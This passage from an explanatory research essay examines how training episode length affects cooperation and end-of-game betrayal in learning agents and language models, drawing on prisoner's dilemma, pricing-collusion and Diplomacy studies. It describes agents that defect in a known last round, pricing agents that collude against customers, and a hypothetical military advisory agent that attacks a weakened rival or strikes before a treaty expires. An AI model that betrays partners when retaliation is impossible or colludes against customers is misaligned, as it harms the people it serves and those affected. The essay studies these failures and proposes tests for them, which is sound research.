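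The Last Moment problem has the same arithmetic, with stakes half as large. Pardo and colleagues write that an agent that can't see the time does best by staying in the safe place in any episode longer than one step. This holds for episodes of three or more steps, but in a two-step episode an agent does better by jumping at random half the time, which earns a quarter of a point on average.

Even a small clue about the time weakens this protection. An agent that merely notices there was no previous round can treat round 1 separately, and occasional defection then benefits it in three-round episodes too. If the limit never changes, an agent that can remember how many rounds it has played also knows how many are left. Pardo and colleagues point out that other observations, such as the distance a robot has covered, can reveal the time, and that a memory of earlier observations can partly make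 up for not observing the time directly.

Counting rounds is useful only to an agent that knows how long the episode is. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played a prisoner's dilemma that always lasted 15 rounds. The prompt gave the current round but not the total, and average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. These models had no earlier episodes to learn the length from. An agent that had played thousands of 15-round episodes could learn that the game ends after round 15.

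### When the opponent learns too

The unforgiving opponent never changes its strategy, so the agent's best plan is still to defect once, in round 10. If the opponent is also learning, it will eventually discover the same defection, and both agents will then have a reason, by backward induction, to defect a round earlier. Each further step back requires that the other agent has already taken the previous one, and that one of them tries the earlier defection at the right time. Designers usually reduce random exploration as training goes on, so defection may stop spreading backward well before it reaches round 1.

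Removing the last round doesn't guarantee cooperation between learners. Jiralerspong and Gidel trained an agent with a standard algorithm in a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. When the agent played against a copy of itself, it soon learned to defect in every round, although better equilibria existed. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) calls such cooperative equilibria "notoriously hard to converge to" for agents that pursue only their own rewards.

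Other learners do reach cooperation. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes agents that move from constant defection to Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. They made this switch more often when they adjusted their estimates in small steps and explored little. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), differences in how fast members of a population learn can determine whether the population ends up defecting unconditionally or cooperating almost optimally. A long future makes cooperation possible for learning agents, but whether they learn to cooperate can depend on details of the algorithm.

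### Pricing agents in short and long episodes

The most direct evidence on episode length comes from pricing software. Two sellers earn more if both charge high prices than if they compete, but each can gain by undercutting the other. When sellers keep prices high without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. This harms customers, but between the sellers it is cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

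Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, trained pairs of agents to sell a limited stock of goods, like the seats on a flight, in a market that reset every 20 periods. Some pairs used DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each possible price, and others used PPO, which directly adjusts the probability of choosing each price. On a scale where 0 means competitive profits, as backward induction predicts, and 1 means monopoly profits, the DQN pairs averaged 0.23 late in training and the PPO pairs 0.43.

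After training, the DQN agents raised their prices together during an episode, then both cut them near the end. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the agents learned that nobody can punish a late defection, but did not extend this reasoning back through earlier rounds to the start. The researchers suspect that agents are unlikely to discover the whole chain of reasoning through random exploration.

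Friedrich and colleagues then varied the length of the training episodes, with 40 pairs of agents for each length. They expected more collusion in longer episodes, which leave more time to punish a price cut, and both algorithms did collude more. But their measure of collusion averages over the whole episode, so it could rise even if the agents behaved the same near the end. If two agents collude fully until they compete in the last two periods, they score 0.9 in an episode of 20 periods and 0.95 in one of 40. Longer episodes also gave the agents more periods of practice if the number of episodes stayed the same. To tell postponed betrayal from stronger cooperation, we would need to know how many periods before the end the price cuts began at each length.

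The limited stock also makes the late price cuts harder to interpret, because sellers who have kept their prices high have more unsold seats near the end and can serve the customers they win by undercutting. When Friedrich and colleagues removed the stock limits, the agents' prices stayed flatter over the episode. In another test, hiding the time and the rival's stock did not significantly hinder collusion. This may be weak evidence about agents without a clock, since each seller could still use its own shrinking stock as one.

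No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this test by varying episode length in training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) came closest in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. To check their method, they trained 1,024 pairs of simpler pricing agents with a reset every 10,000 steps and five pairs with no resets, and their main findings held for both. But at their discount factor of 0.95, a reward 200 steps away has almost no weight, so an agent would hardly respond to a reset thousands of steps away. The comparison therefore can't show the effect of a nearby ending.

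### Changing the prompt instead of the training

Most recent work on horizons and cooperation tests language models that are already trained, varying only the prompt or the length of the test. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), models played a repeated trust game with continuation probabilities from 0.70 to 0.95, or about 3 to 20 expected rounds. An intermediate length worked best, and the effect of longer games varied by model. *SODE* (2026) reports that a prompt stressing the long term made a reasoning model cooperate more steadily with generous partners, but hardly changed a model without reasoning training.

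*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) ran longer versions of its test. The most cooperative models achieved about the same share of the best possible result at every length, while OpenAI's o3 went from completing about 15 tasks to 80 as the test got longer. These models lost nothing by helping, so the extra rounds gave them time to sort out misunderstandings rather than a reason to resist temptation.

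These studies show how a trained model responds to information about the future, but they can't show whether short training episodes would have made it more treacherous. They also don't explain why some language models defect in a known last round. The models could have learned to do so from game theory textbooks, finite training tasks, or both.

### Random endings

Jiralerspong and Gidel recommend random episode lengths, which train the agent with some probability that the game continues after each round. If the chance of stopping is 10% after every round, even an agent that counts rounds perfectly can't find one where it can betray its partner without risking retaliation.

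The distribution of episode lengths matters. If every length from 5 to 15 rounds is equally likely, an agent that counts rounds knows that round 15 is the last, and it already breaks even by defecting in round 14. Software normally needs some maximum length, but a distant one does little harm. With a 10% chance of stopping after each round, only about one episode in 34,000 reaches round 100, so the agent would almost never practise that ending.

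Random endings only keep agents from knowing when the game will end, so they don't protect a weakened ally from betrayal, and agents that learn against each other may still learn to always defect.

### Crediting the agent with what would have followed

Time-limit truncation keeps the fixed length but changes how the agent scores the last step. Pardo and colleagues call their version partial-episode bootstrapping. When an episode stops only because time has run out, the algorithm adds an estimate of the future the agent would have had. Instead of learning from the last reward r alone, it learns from

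r + γ × v,

where v is the estimated value of the situation the agent has reached.

In the ten-round game with γ = 0.9, unending mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and unending mutual defection is worth 10. Cooperating in round 10 now scores 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30, and defecting scores 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. The agent has as strong a reason to cooperate in round 10 as in any other round, even if it knows which round it is. The one-legged robot, trained this way in episodes of 200 steps, learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

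Pardo and colleagues note that the method's estimates have to be reliable, which requires enough exploration, and they recommend varying the starting positions. In a game with allies, an agent that has rarely seen what follows a betrayal could greatly overestimate the value of a broken relationship. The estimate must also account for the betrayal itself. In Diplomacy, an estimate based only on where the armies stand could leave out the fact that a neighbour has just become an enemy.

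Truncation suits tasks that have no natural end. In a Diplomacy tournament that ends after 1908, an agent trained as if play continued would keep its word on the last turn and lose centres to players who didn't. A designer might accept that loss to get an agent that shows restraint, but would then be training it for a different game from the one it plays.

### The same opponents and a public record

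As a remedy, Kramár and colleagues propose having agents play several games against the same opponents. For example, an agent might play two ten-round games against an unforgiving opponent who remembers the first. If the agent defects only in the last round of the second game, it earns 30 + 32 = 62 points. If it defects at the end of the first game, it earns 32 + 10 = 42.

This works only if the agent's return covers both games. If the algorithm resets the sum after each game, the loss of 20 points is never counted, however many games the two play. The opponent must also be able to recognise the agent and remember what it did. The series also has to end, so the last game has the same problem unless the number of games is random too.

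A learning opponent can carry a kind of memory from one episode to the next even without a record of past games, because a betrayal changes what it has learned. Friedrich and colleagues think this is one way agents can reach collusion in finite markets. But ordinary algorithms leave these changes out of the return, so an agent may suffer from them without connecting them to its own betrayal.

When reputations are public, how an agent treats one partner can affect how later partners treat it. Zhu and colleagues tested this with language models in their game of giving between strangers. In the version without a last round, all four reasoning models refused to give when nobody could gossip, but gave between 69% and 100% of the time with gossip. In the finite version, they mostly refused even with gossip, as the theory predicts, although some chat models gave frequently.

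When Zhu and colleagues added two agents that never gave, praised each other and spread false criticism, most models still did better than those two, partly because they checked the gossip against their own experience. Cooperation generally rose when the prompt gave future rewards more weight, but nobody trained these models under different horizons. A reputation could influence an agent in training only if the return included that agent's dealings with later partners.

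### What an agent would carry into a long rivalry

An agent trained in short episodes might later advise one side in a military rivalry that could last for decades. It may have learned to betray when the victim can't retaliate, to betray when the end is near, or to repeat whatever worked in training. These rules can be hard to tell apart in a fixed-length episode, because the victim of a last-round betrayal can't retaliate, but they would lead to very different behaviour in the rivalry.

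| Situation in the rivalry | Betrays when retaliation is impossible | Betrays near the end | Cooperative habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival strong, no end in sight | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint |
| Rival's forces disabled for a week, no end in sight | Attack | Restraint | Restraint |
| Ceasefire about to expire, both armies intact | Restraint | Attack | Restraint |
| Rival has just attacked | Depends on the rival's remaining strength | Depends on the time left | Restraint |

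An agent that watches for weakness would be dangerous at any point in the rivalry. If a cyberattack blinded the rival's radar for a few days in year twelve, the agent could start a war then. A long horizon would deter it only if the rival could recover and retaliate later.

An agent that watches for endings would behave differently depending on how it recognises them. If it learned to count to ten, it might attack in the tenth crisis, no matter how many more were to come. If it learned to respond to a clock running down, it might show restraint for decades and then attack just before a treaty expired, even though both states would still exist the next day.

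A habit of cooperating can leave an agent unable to defend itself. When Jiralerspong and Gidel trained their agent against tit for tat, it learned to cooperate whatever had happened in the previous round. This earned a high score because tit for tat never betrays a cooperator. The agent's record in training would look like reciprocity, but a new opponent could exploit it indefinitely. An agent that learned constant defection would also carry that habit into the rivalry and never discover that its rival was willing to cooperate.

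Lopes de Moraes and De Losso warn in more detail against mistaking habit for deterrence. When they forced one of their trained pricing agents to cut its price for a single period, its partner cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices. Other economists had interpreted this as punishment and forgiveness. But in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the partner also cut its price after the researchers forced the agent to raise its own. In about nine out of ten pairs, the agents returned to the same pattern of prices from every possible starting point.

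On average, an agent could have raised its profits by 17.5% by exploiting its partner optimally. The partners' reactions made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but they would not have deterred a well-planned betrayal. The agents kept their prices high because they had stopped exploring and never tried such a betrayal.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then paired agents that had trained separately and switched off further learning. On their scale from competitive to monopoly prices, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They also matched the agents with a program that cooperates until it is betrayed and then punishes permanently, and 77% of the agents undercut it within four periods. If military agents behaved like this, two that had kept the peace with each other throughout training might stop when one side replaced its software. But these pricing agents were very simple. Their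 entire memory was a table of 225 situations, and larger neural networks may learn more general responses to betrayal.

No study seems to distinguish between the rules an agent might have learned. The Learned Deviator in Diplomacy had no clock, so it could not have learned to watch for the end of the game. Friedrich and colleagues charted how their DQN agents responded to prices at different points in an episode, but the remaining stock fell as time passed, so a change in behaviour could be a response to either time or stock. The pricing agents of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso faced new partners but no approaching end.

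Researchers could test this directly by training agents in ten-round episodes and then changing one thing at a time. They could let the game run for 30 rounds without telling the agent, to see whether it still defects in round 10. They could show it a false clock that marks round 4 as the last. They could also make the opponent unable to retaliate in rounds 4 to 6 only. An agent that defected only under the false clock would have learned to respond to the end of the game, while defecting only against the helpless opponent would suggest that it had learned to exploit weakness. The researchers should repeat these tests with unfamiliar opponents, because an agent that behaves well only with its training partner may have learned neither rule.
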